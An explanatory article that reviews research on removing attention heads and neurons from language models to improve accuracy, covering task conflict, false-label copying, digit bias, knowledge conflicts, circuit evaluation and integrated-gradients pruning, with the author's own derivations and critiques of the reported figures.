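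A head with a negative entry in $x$ helps the task, and a head with a positive entry hurts it, so the same equation could in principle find detrimental heads, though probably less well than it finds essential ones. The method assumes that a few heads have large effects and that these effects roughly add up. A gain of one or two points is hard to detect among the much larger drops that occur whenever a random set includes an essential head, and the equation treats every interaction between heads as noise.

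### A different head for each question

In *Structured Pruning for Diverse Best-of-N Reasoning Optimization*, Nguyen, Nguyen and Nguyen (2025) had already reported gains in mathematics from removing single heads. None of the three is an author of the 2026 paper. They took four models with 1.5 to 8 billion weights, two of them specialized in mathematics, and removed each head in four layers, one head at a time. They tested every variant on MATH500, a set of 500 competition problems in seven subjects.

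The most striking example comes from Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B-Instruct, the smallest of the models. Removing one head in layer 15 raised its accuracy on counting and probability from 63% to 79% and left its accuracy on algebra at 91%. Scores in counting and probability move in steps of about 2.6 points, which implies 38 questions and a gain of six correct answers.

This is much weaker evidence than the held-out results. Nguyen, Nguyen and Nguyen tried removing a dozen or more heads per layer, then reported the gain from the best one on the same questions they had used to choose it. The best of a dozen noisy scores will usually beat the intact model even if no head is harmful. Their claim that pruning "consistently produces positive gains" refers only to the best head for each subject and layer.

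Some removals made the models much less accurate. Without head 3 of the first layer, accuracy on algebra fell from 91% to 6% in the small mathematics model, from 97% to 36% in the larger mathematics model, and from 94% to 2% in the general-purpose Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. Nguyen, Nguyen and Nguyen mentioned these drops but didn't investigate them.

They then used head removal to vary a model's answers. In best-of-N sampling, a model produces $N$ answers to a question and some scoring method selects one. The answers normally differ because the model chooses its words partly at random, but in their method, SPRINT, they differ because the model produces each one with a different head missing.

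SPRINT learns which heads to remove for which question. It represents each question and each head as a vector. Training on 1,500 questions with known answers moves each question's vector closer to the vectors of heads whose removal led to a right answer. It also pushes apart the vectors of heads whose removal succeeds and fails on the same questions, since using both would add little variety. For a new question, SPRINT finds the $N$ nearest heads and generates $N$ answers, each with a different one of those heads removed. The experiments used only the smallest model and chose from the heads in five of its layers.

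For nearly every value of $N$, SPRINT did better than ordinary random sampling on both MATH500 and GSM8K, a set of simpler word problems. But the measure was Pass@N, which counts a question as solved if at least one of the $N$ answers is right, so one right answer out of four scores the same as four. Practical use also requires a way to pick out the right answer, and the experiment used an oracle that already knew it.

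Pass@N can be high even if no head is harmful overall, because different removals can change different answers, and on any question the model gets wrong, some components pushed it towards the wrong answer. The result for $N = 1$ is more interesting, because SPRINT then sees only the question, picks one head and produces one answer. The largest improvements came with $N$ between 1 and 4. However, the listed comparisons were with random sampling at three levels of randomness and with heads drawn at random from a list that had done well in training. They did not include the intact model choosing its most probable word at each step, which is how the pruned models produced their answers.

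### Why training should already have removed harmful parts

If removing three heads raises accuracy, why didn't training shrink them? As explained earlier, training should shrink any component that raises the average loss, unless shrinking it would raise the loss before lowering it. We can rule out that exception for one kind of component. The following argument is mine and doesn't come from these papers.

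Take a component whose output goes straight to the logits, without any later layer reading it, and treat the final rescaling step of the network as fixed. Multiply the component's output by a number $g$, so that $g = 1$ is the intact network and $g = 0$ is the network with the component removed. (Nam and colleagues put the same kind of dial on every head.) For one training example, the logit of token $k$ is then $r_k + g\,d_k$, where $d_k$ is the component's contribution and $r_k$ is the sum of all the others. If the right token is $y$, the loss is

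$$L(g) = \log \sum_k e^{\,r_k + g d_k} - (r_y + g\,d_y)$$

Write $p_k$ for the probability that the network gives to token $k$, and $\bar d = \sum_k p_k d_k$ for the average contribution under those probabilities. Differentiating twice gives

$$L'(g) = \bar d - d_y, \qquad L''(g) = \sum_k p_k\,(d_k - \bar d)^2$$

The second derivative is a variance, so it is never negative. The loss is therefore convex in $g$, meaning its graph never bends downwards. The average loss over all training examples is also convex, because it is an average of convex functions.

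Now look at the slope at $g = 1$. Multiplying the component's output by $g$ has the same effect as multiplying its output weights by $g$. If training has converged, small changes to those weights no longer lower the average loss, so the slope is zero. A convex curve lies on or above each of its tangents, which means that

$$L(0) \;\ge\; L(1) - L'(1) \;=\; L(1)$$

where $L$ now stands for the average training loss. Removing the component cannot lower it.

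Many models are trained with weight decay, a penalty on large weights, which strengthens the conclusion. The penalty pulls the weights towards zero, so training settles where larger weights would still lower the loss measured without the penalty. The slope $L'(1)$ is then negative, and removing the component raises the average training loss by at least the size of that slope.

### Where the argument stops applying

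The argument applies to the average loss over all the training data, so a component can still be harmful on part of the data. Suppose half of the training questions are about geography and half about history, with two options each. A component raises the right answer's logit by 1 relative to the wrong one's on geography questions and lowers it by 1 on history questions. In the intact network, the right answer is ahead by 1 on both subjects, so the loss on each is 0.31. The slopes of the loss on the two subjects cancel, so training doesn't change the component. Removing it changes the lead to 0 on geography and 2 on history. The average loss rises from 0.31 to 0.41, but the loss on history falls from 0.31 to 0.13.

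Similarly, the link between training and removal may not hold on new data. Training balances a component's effects over the training text, in the proportions in which it appeared. A benchmark such as HellaSwag has its own format and mix of subjects. The three models were also trained in several stages, and a component whose effects balanced at the end of the last stage may not balance on text from an earlier one.

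A more serious restriction is that the argument requires a component to act only directly, and almost none do. In a standard transformer layer, the neurons take the output of that layer's heads as input. Even a head in the last layer therefore acts partly through other components, and only the last layer's neurons meet the condition exactly. When later components respond to a head, the terms $r_k$ also change with $g$. The loss then need not be convex, and it can rise as the head is turned down, then fall again before the head reaches zero. The argument therefore doesn't strictly apply to any of the heads that Nguyen, Bair and Kolter removed. It may be a fair approximation for heads near the end of the network, but they don't report which heads their search selected.

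Training may also stop before it converges. If the average loss still has a positive slope $s$ at $g = 1$, the inequality becomes $L(0) \ge L(1) - s$, so removing a directly acting component can lower the training loss by at most $s$. A component that meets every condition can still lower accuracy, because the convexity applies only to the loss.

### Two tasks that need different weights

The toy model in the 2026 paper isolates the conflict between tasks. It trains on unlimited noise-free data and reaches the best possible average, so neither new data nor unfinished training can explain a gain.

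To recall, the inputs are $U$ and $V$ on task A, where the correct output is $bV$, and $U$ and $W$ on task B, where it is $aU + cW$. Nguyen, Bair and Kolter show that their small attention model computes exactly $w_0 U + w_1 V + w_2 W$, with one coefficient for each variable. Because the variables are independent, the products between them average out to zero, and the mean squared errors (which the paper calls risks) are

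$$R_A = w_0^2 + (w_1 - b)^2, \qquad R_B = (w_0 - a)^2 + (w_2 - c)^2$$

Training minimizes the joint loss $\tfrac14 (R_A + R_B)$. The variables $V$ and $W$ each matter to only one task, so training can set $w_1 = b$ and $w_2 = c$ and fit them perfectly. The coefficient $w_0$ appears in both risks, and since

$$w_0^2 + (w_0 - a)^2 = 2\left(w_0 - \tfrac{a}{2}\right)^2 + \tfrac{a^2}{2}$$

the best value is the compromise of $a/2$.

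With $a = 2$, as in the earlier example, that compromise is $w_0 = 1$. If we multiply the part of the model that handles $U$ by $g$, then $w_0 = g$ and the errors are as follows.

| $g$ | Risk on task A | Risk on task B | Joint loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (removed) | 0 | 4 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 2.25 | 0.625 |
| 1 (as trained) | 1 | 1 | 0.5 |
| 1.5 | 2.25 | 0.25 | 0.625 |
| 2 | 4 | 0 | 1 |

As the general argument requires, the joint loss is convex and flat at $g = 1$, where the slopes of the two risks, +2 and −2, cancel. Someone who tested only task A would conclude that this part was harmful, while someone who tested only task B would conclude that it was useful but too weak, since doubling it brings the error on task B to zero.

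### How the conflict ends up in one head

This doesn't yet explain why removing a head should help. The toy model has three heads, and each coefficient is the sum of their contributions. The loss depends only on these sums, so every way of dividing them among the heads gives the same loss. Suppose $a = 2$ and $b = 3$, and each head supplies a third of every coefficient. Deleting one head then reduces $w_0$ from 1 to 2/3, which on its own would help task A, but it also reduces $w_1$ from 3 to 2, so the risk on task A rises from 1 to 1.44. Deleting a head can avoid this trade-off only if the head that handles $U$ does not also handle $V$.

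Nguyen, Bair and Kolter prove that gradient descent, the usual method of adjusting weights in small steps, concentrates each variable in a single head if the starting weights are small enough. In their model, a head has four adjustable numbers for each variable. Two of them, $q$ and $k$, determine where the head attends, and the other two, $v$ and $o$, determine what it passes on. Its contribution to the variable's coefficient is

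$$c = o\,v\,\tanh(qk)$$

$\tanh$ is almost equal to its input when the input is small, so at the start of training the contribution is roughly the product of the four numbers. Each number grows at a rate proportional to the product of the other three times the remaining error in the coefficient. A head with tiny weights therefore hardly changes for a long time and then grows very quickly.

In a simplified case, a head's starting value strongly affects how soon it grows. If all four numbers start at $u_0$ and stay equal to a common value $u$, and the remaining error stays at 1, then $u$ grows at the rate $u^3$ and would become infinite after a time of $1/(2u_0^2)$. A head that starts at 0.1 would reach that point after 50 units of time, and one that starts at 0.05 would take 200. If the product of the four numbers is negative at the start, the head has the wrong sign, and its numbers must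 first shrink until the smallest one passes through zero, which delays its growth further.

In actual training, the error shrinks from 1 towards zero as the fastest head grows and supplies more of the variable's required coefficient. Once almost no error is left, nothing drives the slower heads to grow. If the starting weights are of size $\alpha$, the theorem guarantees that the slower heads' weights stay of order $\alpha$ throughout training. Their contributions to the coefficient stay of order $\alpha^4$, which is negligible when $\alpha$ is small.

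*Training Dynamics of Multi-Head Softmax Attention for In-Context Learning* (2024) proved a similar result for a model that learns several regression tasks. Progress is slow at first, then each head specializes in one task and the loss drops rapidly. In the 2026 model, the heads divide up the input variables instead of the tasks, so one head can end up handling a variable that needs different treatment in two tasks.

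### The probability of a beneficial head

Which head takes a given variable depends only on the random starting weights. Each of the three heads is equally likely to take it, and the outcomes for $U$, $V$ and $W$ are independent. Whichever head takes $U$, the chance that $V$ goes to one of the other two is 2/3, and the chance for $W$ is also 2/3. The probability that $U$ has a head to itself is therefore

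$$\tfrac{2}{3} \times \tfrac{2}{3} = \tfrac{4}{9}$$

In that case, deleting the head removes $U$ and barely changes the coefficients of $V$ and $W$, which gives the result in the table. The theorem covers this case, but task A can improve without meeting its condition. If $U$ shares a head with $W$, deleting that head improves task A just as much, because task A does not use $W$, though task B then loses $W$ as well. There is therefore a 2/3 probability that some head exists whose removal brings the error on task A almost to zero.

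The calculations with $w_0$ are easy to check by hand, but the proof that each variable ends up in one head is long and depends on several simplifications. The model has one layer, it receives the three variables already separated, and its weight matrices can't mix them. Training uses the exact average over all possible inputs at every step. Nguyen, Bair and Kolter disclose that they used OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra to help construct and prove the theorems, and say they checked the results themselves.

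### From the toy model to the language models

The theorem proves that successful training can produce a head worth removing for one task, but it does not show that this happened in SmolLM3, Qwen2.5 or Llama-3.2.

If task conflict is the cause, removing the heads should make the models worse at something else. But for the language models, the paper reports only the change on the task used to select the heads. We don't know whether SmolLM3 became worse at programming, or at answering questions about a passage, when it gained 13 points in arithmetic. The closest thing to direct evidence of such a trade-off comes from the multilingual models, where one head appeared useful for Swahili and harmful for most other languages.

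There are other possible causes. *Automated Attention Pattern Discovery at Scale in Large Language Models* attributes its own gains from zeroing a few heads to a "resource race" between competing circuits that removing the heads resolves. The paper states this as a belief and doesn't test it. If the competing circuits all served the same task, removing one might improve performance on that task without reducing it on any other. On BoolQ, the removal may just have made the model more likely to give the more common answer.

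Some of this could be checked with little compute by removing each of the twelve selected sets of heads, running the model on the other three benchmarks, and measuring its loss on a sample of text like the training data. If arithmetic improved while scores on the other benchmarks fell, that would support the idea of task conflict. If neither the scores nor the loss got worse, the toy model would be a poor guide to what those heads were doing.

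## Heads and neurons that favour a known wrong answer

Nguyen, Bair and Kolter found which heads to remove by trial and error, without learning what the heads computed. Researchers who already know which wrong answer to expect can search more directly for the components that raise that answer's logit, remove them, and check whether the model then gives the right answer.

### Copying false labels

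A language model can often pick up a task from examples in its prompt. If the prompt lists "onions: plant/vegetable" and "hockey: sport" and ends with "horse:", the model should answer "animal". Halawi, Denain and Steinhardt (2023), in *Overthinking the Truth*, studied what happens when the example labels are false. They tested GPT-J, an open model from 2021 with 6 billion weights, on 14 text-classification datasets with up to 40 examples per prompt. For the false examples, they swapped the labels consistently, so every plant might be labelled "sport". Average accuracy was 65.5% with true labels and 37.4% with false ones. The model was mostly imitating the false examples rather than getting confused. On tasks with more than two labels, it chose the swapped label about twice as often after 40 false examples as with none.

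Halawi and colleagues used a method called the logit lens to see where in the network this happened. It applies the model's final readout step to the residual stream after each layer, skipping the later layers. Accuracy was similar with true and false labels up to about layer 13 of 28, after which it kept rising with true labels but fell with false ones. On all but one dataset, stopping after layer 16 gave better answers to the false-label prompts than running the whole model.

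Attention heads caused most of the fall in accuracy. Zeroing every head after layer 16 raised accuracy with false labels from 37.4% to 47.6% and lowered accuracy with true labels by about one point. Zeroing the neurons in those layers changed little. In the larger GPT-NeoX, however, zeroing the late heads lowered accuracy with false labels from 45.2% to 44.4%.

The next step was to find the particular heads that copy the labels. For a head $h$ and a final input $x$, let $\mathrm{Att}^h(x, y_i)$ be the attention that the head pays to the label $y_i$ of example $i$. The head's score is

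$$PM^h = \sum_{i:\,\text{same class}} \mathrm{Att}^h(x,y_i) \;-\; \frac{1}{n-1}\sum_{i:\,\text{other class}} \mathrm{Att}^h(x,y_i)$$

where $n$ is the number of possible labels and "same class" means that example $i$ really belongs to the same class as $x$. With three labels, a head that puts 0.6 of its attention on the labels of same-class examples and 0.2 on the rest scores 0.6 − 0.1 = 0.5. If the classes are equally common, a head that attends evenly to all the labels scores zero.

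Halawi and colleagues calculated the scores on a toy dataset of plants, sports and animals, took the five heads with the highest scores (about 1% of the total), and set their outputs to zero on the 14 real datasets. They call these five heads false induction heads, after the induction heads described earlier, which also attend to what followed an earlier matching case. On the toy dataset, the five heads raised the false label's logit by an average of 6.5 more than the true label's. For random sets of five heads, the average difference was −0.04.

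Removing the five heads reduced the gap between accuracy with true labels and accuracy with false labels by an average of 38.9%. The gap also shrinks if accuracy with true labels falls, so a smaller gap doesn't necessarily mean better answers. The last column below gives a rough estimate of how accuracy with false labels changed, calculated from the other columns. The estimate is rough because the reductions are percentages averaged across datasets.

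| Misleading labels | Gap before (points) | Reduction in gap | Change with true labels (points) | Implied change with misleading labels (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All swapped | 28 | 38.9% | −1.3 | about +10 |
| Half swapped | 12 | 15.1% | −2.4 | about −0.5 |
| Chosen at random | 15 | 31.5% | −1.6 | about +3 |

The heads were clearly detrimental when every label was false, but when half were false, removing them probably didn't improve accuracy, and the results varied widely between datasets. The gap shrank by 47% on AGNews, which involves sorting news articles by topic, but grew by 5% on Ethos, a test of hate-speech detection, and by 20% on SICK, a test of whether one sentence follows from another.

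Removing five random heads had a much smaller effect. With half the labels swapped, it widened the gap by an average of 16.5%, but the average change was close to zero outside a single dataset, where the gap grew by more than 200%. An increase that large usually means the gap was tiny to begin with.

This is good evidence for the case where all the labels are false. Halawi and colleagues chose the heads on one dataset and measured the effect on others. On a two-label task, they count an answer as correct if the right label's probability is above that label's median across the dataset, so a gain can't come from the common artefact of making the model favour one label everywhere. They ablated the heads only by setting their outputs to zero, and they suggest trying averages instead.

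### Following the examples when they are right

A prompt that consistently labels plants as sports may contain a mistake, or it may define a code the user wants the model to follow. Ye, Jia and Ren (2025) studied an arithmetic version of this in *Function Induction and Task Generalization*, using prompts that give sums such as "1+1=3" and "2+2=5" and then ask for 3+3. A model that follows the pattern answers 7.

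Gemma-2, a 9-billion-weight model, gave the off-by-one answer 86% of the time after 16 examples. Ye and colleagues traced this to three groups of heads. In each example, the first group attends from the answer to the preceding equals sign, where the model has already prepared the ordinary sum, and appears to detect the mismatch. At the final equals sign, the second group attends to the earlier answers and supplies the "add one" operation, and the third group seems to combine the results. The heads in the second group add one jointly. One raises the logit of the next number up, another raises the logits of all larger digits, and a third lowers the logit of the ordinary answer.

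Ye and colleagues then ablated six heads in the second group. Accuracy at off-by-one addition fell from 86% to 0%, and accuracy at ordinary addition rose from at most 14% to 100%. Ablating six random heads had little effect. The six heads are therefore very detrimental if the ordinary sum counts as correct, but the model needs them for off-by-one addition, which is the task in the prompt. The ablation may overstate their effect, because the replacement outputs came from the same prompts with ordinary sums and could themselves have pushed the model towards ordinary addition.

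Ye and colleagues found that the mechanism also operates outside this artificial task, in base-8 addition (where 5 + 5 is written 12), Caesar ciphers (which shift each letter a fixed number of places along the alphabet), and multiple-choice questions with shifted answer letters.

These heads differ from the ones that Halawi and colleagues removed from GPT-J. The models differ too, and copying a label is simpler than working out an operation, so the comparison is an analogy. But it shows a limit of the earlier test, which measured the harm from removing heads on classification tasks with familiar labels. A model can often do such tasks without any examples. Removal might do much more harm on a task that the model can learn only from the prompt.

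### Neurons that favour the digit 1

In many collections of numbers, small leading digits are more common than large ones. Benford's law gives the probability that a number starts with digit $d$ as $\log_{10}(1 + 1/d)$, which is about 30% for 1 and under 5% for 9. In *Benford's Curse*, Shao, Lu and Yang (2025) found a similar skew in a large training corpus and suspected that it makes language models write too many small digits. They built a set of arithmetic and algebra problems whose correct answers contain every digit equally often. The digit 1 often made up more than 12% of the digits Mistral 7B produced, when 10% would be correct. The first wrong digit in an answer was even more likely to be small.

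Shao and colleagues then looked for neurons that favour the digit 1. Comparing what a neuron adds to the residual stream with the stored vector for each token ranks the whole vocabulary by how much the neuron favours it. If $r_i$ is the rank of digit $i$, the neuron's score for the digit 1 is

$$\frac{r_0 + r_1 + \dots + r_9}{r_1}$$

If the digit 1 ranks 10th and the other nine rank around 1,000th, the score is about 900. If all ten digits rank about equally, the score is about 10. The score measures how selective the neuron is but not how much it contributes. Multiplying a vector by a positive number doesn't change the ranking, so a barely active neuron can score as high as a very active one.

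They switched off the top 0.01% of neurons only while the model was writing digits, and forced it to produce a digit at those points. Some corrections are easy to understand. In one equation, the intact model miscopied 14100 as 14110, but the pruned model copied it correctly.

Shao and colleagues report how many wrong answers became right and how much total accuracy changed. Subtracting the second number from the first gives the share of answers that went from right to wrong. The table averages each model's results over four tasks, as percentages of all questions.

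| Model | Corrected | Broken | Net change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 0.62 | 0.40 | +0.22 |
| Mistral 7B | 1.01 | 1.30 | −0.29 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 4.56 | 3.95 | +0.61 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 1.73 | 1.62 | +0.11 |

Across the sixteen combinations of model and task, pruning corrected 2.0% of answers and made 1.8% wrong that had been right. Accuracy rose in eleven cases, fell in four and stayed the same in one. The largest gain was 1.34 percentage points, for Qwen on predicting the next term of a sequence, and the largest loss was 1.42 points, for Mistral on the same task. Most of these changes are too small to distinguish from chance. Each task has a little over 1,000 questions, so a change of 0.2 points is about two answers.

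Removing the bias did not reliably make the models more accurate. When Mistral had to find roots to the nearest integer, this cut the share of 1s in its output from 21.6% to 10.7%, but its accuracy also fell, from 0.93% to 0.85%. Mistral could barely do the task to begin with, and writing fewer 1s didn't help it find the right digits. Suppressing 1s can also break a correct answer, because 1 is sometimes the right digit.

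Shao and colleagues say their aim was to test whether the bias causes errors, not to raise overall accuracy. They argue that the corrections are unlikely to be coincidental, and the examples they print support this. But almost any disturbance will turn some wrong answers into right ones, and their main results include no comparison with pruning random neurons. It is therefore unclear how many of the corrections depended on the choice of neurons.

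### When the prompt contradicts the model's memory

A model may have learned that the capital of France is Paris and then read a prompt that says it is Rome. In *Cutting Off the Head Ends the Conflict*, Jin, Cao and colleagues (2024) looked for the heads that determine which answer the model gives. They call a head that promotes the stored answer a memory head and one that promotes the prompt's answer a context head. Which kind is harmful depends on whether the stored answer or the prompt is out of date.

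To score a head's support for the prompt's answer, they ran the model on the original prompt and again with a meaningless placeholder in place of "Rome". They then reran the original prompt, replacing the head's output with its output from the placeholder run and keeping every other head's output unchanged. The score is how much less the model favoured the prompt's answer over the stored one after this swap. Unlike the importance score of Michel and colleagues, it keeps its sign, so a head with a strongly negative score is a candidate for removal. Because the other heads are held fixed, the score excludes any self-repair they may perform when the head is actually deleted.

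Jin and colleagues scored heads only on questions about capital cities that each model could answer correctly from memory. They then pruned a small percentage of the heads, usually 5%, choosing the percentage on a separate development set. Averaged over eight models, pruning the heads that opposed the stored answer, which was the true one in these tests, raised its share of responses from 49.7% to 93.7% and so greatly improved accuracy. Pruning the heads that opposed the prompt's answer raised that answer's share from 50.3% to 88.8%, which greatly reduced accuracy.

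The same heads had some effect on other kinds of fact, though it was often smaller. In GPT-2 XL, a larger version of GPT-2, the share of stored answers rose from 59% to 98% for capitals, from 42% to 74% for official languages and from 37% to 51% for the countries where cities are located.

A more practical test used 1,000 questions from Natural Questions, a collection of real search queries, with five retrieved passages in each prompt. It measured recall, or whether the right answer appears in the model's output.

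| Model | Intact | Instruction to use the passages | 3% of heads pruned | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL | 45.6 | 47.6 | 52.2 | 54.0 |
| GPT-J | 54.8 | 57.4 | 58.6 | 59.6 |
| OPT-2.7B | 51.4 | 54.1 | 55.4 | 56.7 |

Jin and colleagues report an average improvement of 6.2 points, but their results show that this figure includes the effect of the written instruction. The instruction alone gained 2.4 points. Pruning alone gained 4.8, which is still a real improvement on an ordinary task, given that the heads were chosen on a quite different one. However, the test favours models that trust the prompt, because the researchers made sure that at least one of the five passages was relevant. The same pruning could do harm if the retrieved passages were wrong. Jin and colleagues also acknowledge that they didn't explore how pruning affects the models' other abilities.

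Li, Chen and Tong (2025), in *Taming Knowledge Conflicts in Language Models*, found that whether a head acts as a memory head or a context head depends on how the prompt presents the false fact. They gave Gemma-2b, a model with 2 billion weights, either a single false sentence or a coherent paragraph of made-up supporting evidence. With the single sentence, they picked the four heads whose removal most increased the probability of the prompt's answer. With the paragraph, removing two of those heads instead lowered that probability, by 0.17 and 0.13.

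The effect was similar for whole blocks of heads or neurons. Removing almost any block made the true answer less probable on prompts with no false information, but more probable on prompts with the false paragraph, so a test using only the latter would have made nearly the whole network look harmful. Removing a block raised the true answer's probability under all three conditions for only six of the model's 26 attention blocks and one of its 26 blocks of neurons. Those seven are the best candidates for harming factual recall in general, but the evidence comes from one model and one dataset of capital cities.

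As in the earlier two-head examples, the effects of removing individual heads don't simply add up. Li and colleagues selected heads whose removal helped the true answer when each was removed alone, then removed several at once while the model answered prompts containing the false paragraph. The true answer's average probability rose from 0.03 to 0.12 with one head removed and 0.24 with three, but fell back to 0.14 with ten. They attribute the mixed roles of heads to conflicts between training tasks, as Nguyen, Bair and Kolter do in their toy model.

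Their own method adjusts heads' outputs instead of relying on permanent deletion. It selects only heads that help under every type of conflict, records their outputs in one run of the intact model, and adds scaled copies of those outputs in a second run. Because the copies come from the first run, correcting one head doesn't change the correction to the next.

### Circuits that lose the model's errors

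In the experiments so far, researchers started with a wrong answer and looked for components that promote it. Zhang, Geng and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Circuit Evaluation*, instead started with circuits that earlier methods had identified as responsible for a task. They ablated everything else and checked whether the model still made the same mistakes.

The main test was a name task for GPT-2 small. Given "Then, Sara and Courtney went to the hospital. Courtney gave a bone to", the model should prefer Sara to Courtney. It chose the wrong name on 884 of 100,000 such prompts. Researchers had built one of the four circuits by hand in earlier work. It keeps all the neurons and 26 heads, each at one position in the sentence. The other three came from the automated methods ACDC, EAP-IG and Edge Pruning. With the omitted parts replaced by averages, the circuits gave the same answer as the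 model on 97.3 to 99.5% of the prompts that the model got right, but on only 11.4 to 41.7% of those it got wrong.

Each prompt has only two possible answers, so a circuit that doesn't repeat the model's error is correct. The isolated circuits gave the right name on 58 to 89% of the prompts that the whole model got wrong. This doesn't make them more accurate overall, because the model is right 99% of the time and even a small loss on the prompts it gets right can outweigh the corrections. The agreement rates imply roughly the following numbers per 100,000 prompts:

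| Circuit | Right answers lost | Errors corrected | Net change in right answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Built by hand | 500 | 750 | +250 |
| ACDC | 2,700 | 780 | −1,900 |
| EAP-IG | 900 | 520 | −380 |
| Edge Pruning | 1,700 | 780 | −900 |

Only the hand-built circuit seems to do better than the whole model, and only slightly. On a separate set of 26,000 prompts, it corrected about 193 errors and lost about 170 right answers, a difference that could easily be chance. The result also depends on a favourable kind of ablation, which replaces the outputs of the removed parts with averages from other sentences with the same template. Those averages still carry information about the sentence's form. When Zhang and colleagues used outputs from individual sentences instead, the circuit matched only 91.2% of the model's right answers.

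The parts left out of the hand-built circuit must have been pushing the model towards the wrong name on the prompts where it failed. To test whether the errors were just close calls that any disturbance might flip, Zhang and colleagues paired each one with a right answer that the model gave by a similarly small margin. The circuit preserved 94.9% of those right answers but only 14.8% of the errors, whereas random disturbance would have flipped both at similar rates.

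They next searched the omitted heads for those responsible. On the 26,000 fresh prompts, the hand-built circuit had reproduced 14.2% of the errors. Restoring 63 head outputs, each from one head at one position, raised that share to 75.1%, while comparable random additions reached a median of 29%. Removing those 63 outputs from the enlarged circuit would increase its right answers by about 240, or 0.9 percentage points. Together, the outputs therefore reduce accuracy within that circuit, though not necessarily within the whole model.

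The heads that write the wrong name are the same ones that normally write the right one, so deleting them would damage performance on the task. In the hand-built circuit, one group of heads detects which name occurs twice, and a later group uses that signal to copy the other name to the output. Some of the restored heads read the object in the sentence, such as "bone", and alter the signal. Zhang and colleagues studied the 137 additional errors that the enlarged circuit reproduced. When they inserted only the altered signal into the hand-built circuit, it chose the wrong name on 120 of them. When they replaced the information about the object with information about "snack", the circuit chose the right name again on 107.

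This pattern didn't hold on a second task, in which a small four-layer model had to choose the next argument name in a Python function's documentation. The EAP-IG circuit reproduced 69.4% of the model's errors, so most of the computation behind them was inside the circuit, but it preserved only 65.6% of the right answers.

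## Removing the neurons with the highest attribution scores

Engineers who prune a network to make it smaller usually delete the parts with the lowest scores. Ali, Katz and colleagues (2025) instead deleted the neurons with the highest attribution scores in *Detecting and Pruning Prominent but Detrimental Neurons in Large Language Models*. Removing a large share of those neurons from a single layer raised the accuracy of four language models on every English benchmark tested. The oldest model, Llama-2-7B-Chat, rose from 44.90% to 49.68% on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering 57 subjects.

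Ali and colleagues explain this by shortcuts, which are spurious features that a model learns to rely on. For example, a keyword might appear mostly in training questions whose answer is "no". The keyword then makes the model confident in "no", which helps where the pattern holds and misleads the model elsewhere. They suspect that some of the most influential neurons implement such shortcuts, and that removing these neurons makes the model rely on more general knowledge. They remove influential neurons and check whether accuracy rises, without starting from a particular shortcut or a known wrong answer, whereas Halawi and colleagues started from false labels.

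### Integrated gradients

The straight-line attribution score described earlier is inaccurate where the function bends. For example, $f(x) = x/(1+x)$ rises quickly and then flattens out. Moving $x$ from 0 to 4 raises $f$ from 0 to 0.8. But the slope, $1/(1+x)^2$, is only 0.04 at $x = 4$, so the straight-line score is 4 × 0.04 = 0.16, a fifth of the true effect.

Sundararajan, Taly and Yan proposed a remedy, integrated gradients, in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (2017). It replaces the slope at the end point with the average slope on the way there from a baseline value $x'$:

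$$\mathrm{IG}(x) = (x - x')\int_0^1 f'\big(x' + \alpha(x - x')\big)\,d\alpha$$

In the example, the average slope between 0 and 4 is 0.2, so the score is 4 × 0.2 = 0.8, which equals the true effect. This always holds with one variable, because integrating a function's slope gives the change in the function. A computer has to approximate the integral by averaging the slope at a limited number of points. Using the four points 1, 2, 3 and 4 gives a score of 0.46, and using a hundred evenly spaced points gives 0.78.

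With several variables, they all move away from the baseline together, and each variable's score uses the average slope of $f$ with respect to that variable. The scores still add up to the total change in $f$, which is called completeness. But a variable's score may no longer equal the effect of removing that variable alone. If $f(x,y) = xy$ and both variables are 1, each scores 0.5, although setting either to 0 reduces $f$ from 1 to 0. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan acknowledge that they didn't address such interactions.

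They also claimed that integrated gradients were the only method to satisfy certain axioms. Other researchers found counterexamples, but *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (Lundstrom and Razaviyayn, 2023) gives four sets of axioms that single out the method within a class of alternatives. The axioms concern how to divide a model's output among its causes, not whether the output is correct.

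### Scoring a neuron and searching the layers

Ali and colleagues apply the method to a neuron's weight instead of an input. For a question $q$, let $M(q)$ be the highest logit that the model gives to any token. They raise the weight of neuron $j$ from zero to its trained value $\hat w_j$ and add up the resulting changes in the top logit. If $M(q; w)$ is the top logit when that weight equals $w$, the score is

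$$\mathrm{IG}_j(q) = \int_0^{\hat w_j} \frac{\partial M(q; w)}{\partial w}\, dw$$

Only one variable changes in this formula, so the integral equals $M(q;\hat w_j) - M(q;0)$, the amount by which the top logit falls when the neuron is set to zero. The score measures the effect of zero ablation on the answer with the highest logit, whether or not that answer is correct, so it requires no labels.

They probably didn't compute the scores quite this way, because scoring all 352,256 neurons in Llama-2-7B-Chat took 4.38 seconds per question, far too little time to run the model separately for each neuron. They presumably scaled many neurons together. Each score would then be a share of a joint effect, as in the $xy$ example, and would only approximate the effect of removing that neuron alone.

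They averaged each neuron's score over ten questions from the task. Then, for each layer, they removed the highest-scoring 5%, 10% and so on up to 40% of its neurons, measured accuracy, and kept the best combination of layer and fraction. Llama-2-7B-Chat has 32 layers of 11,008 neurons, so the eight fractions give 256 settings, each removing between about 550 and 4,400 neurons. They used the attribution scores only to choose which neurons in a layer to remove first, and had to measure accuracy to find out whether removing them helped. In some layers, it made the model worse.

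In these models, a neuron's activation is the product of two numbers, one of which acts as a gate. Ali and colleagues removed neurons by zeroing the weights behind the gate. When they zeroed the weights behind the other factor instead, Llama 3.1's accuracy on BoolQ, the yes/no test, was half a point lower. Zeroing either factor makes the product zero, so the two removals have the same effect on any given neuron, and the difference in accuracy must come from which neurons each version selected. Ali and colleagues offer a different explanation, suggesting that shortcuts may reside mainly in the gates.

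### The gains

The table shows accuracy before and after pruning, in percent. In XNLI, the model judges whether one sentence follows from another. In SST2 and SST5, it classifies how positive a film review is, using two and five labels respectively. In Balanced COPA, it picks the more likely cause or effect of an event.

| Task | Llama 2 7B | Llama 3.1 8B | Mistral 7B | Qwen2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
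| XNLI | 63.11 → 63.78 | 59.34 → 61.03 | 66.68 → 69.64 | 65.66 → 70.45 |
| MMLU | 44.90 → 49.68 | 63.54 → 66.78 | 60.66 → 62.69 | 70.17 → 74.59 |
| SST2 | 88.63 → 93.54 | 88.87 → 92.14 | 87.95 → 92.43 | 87.61 → 90.36 |
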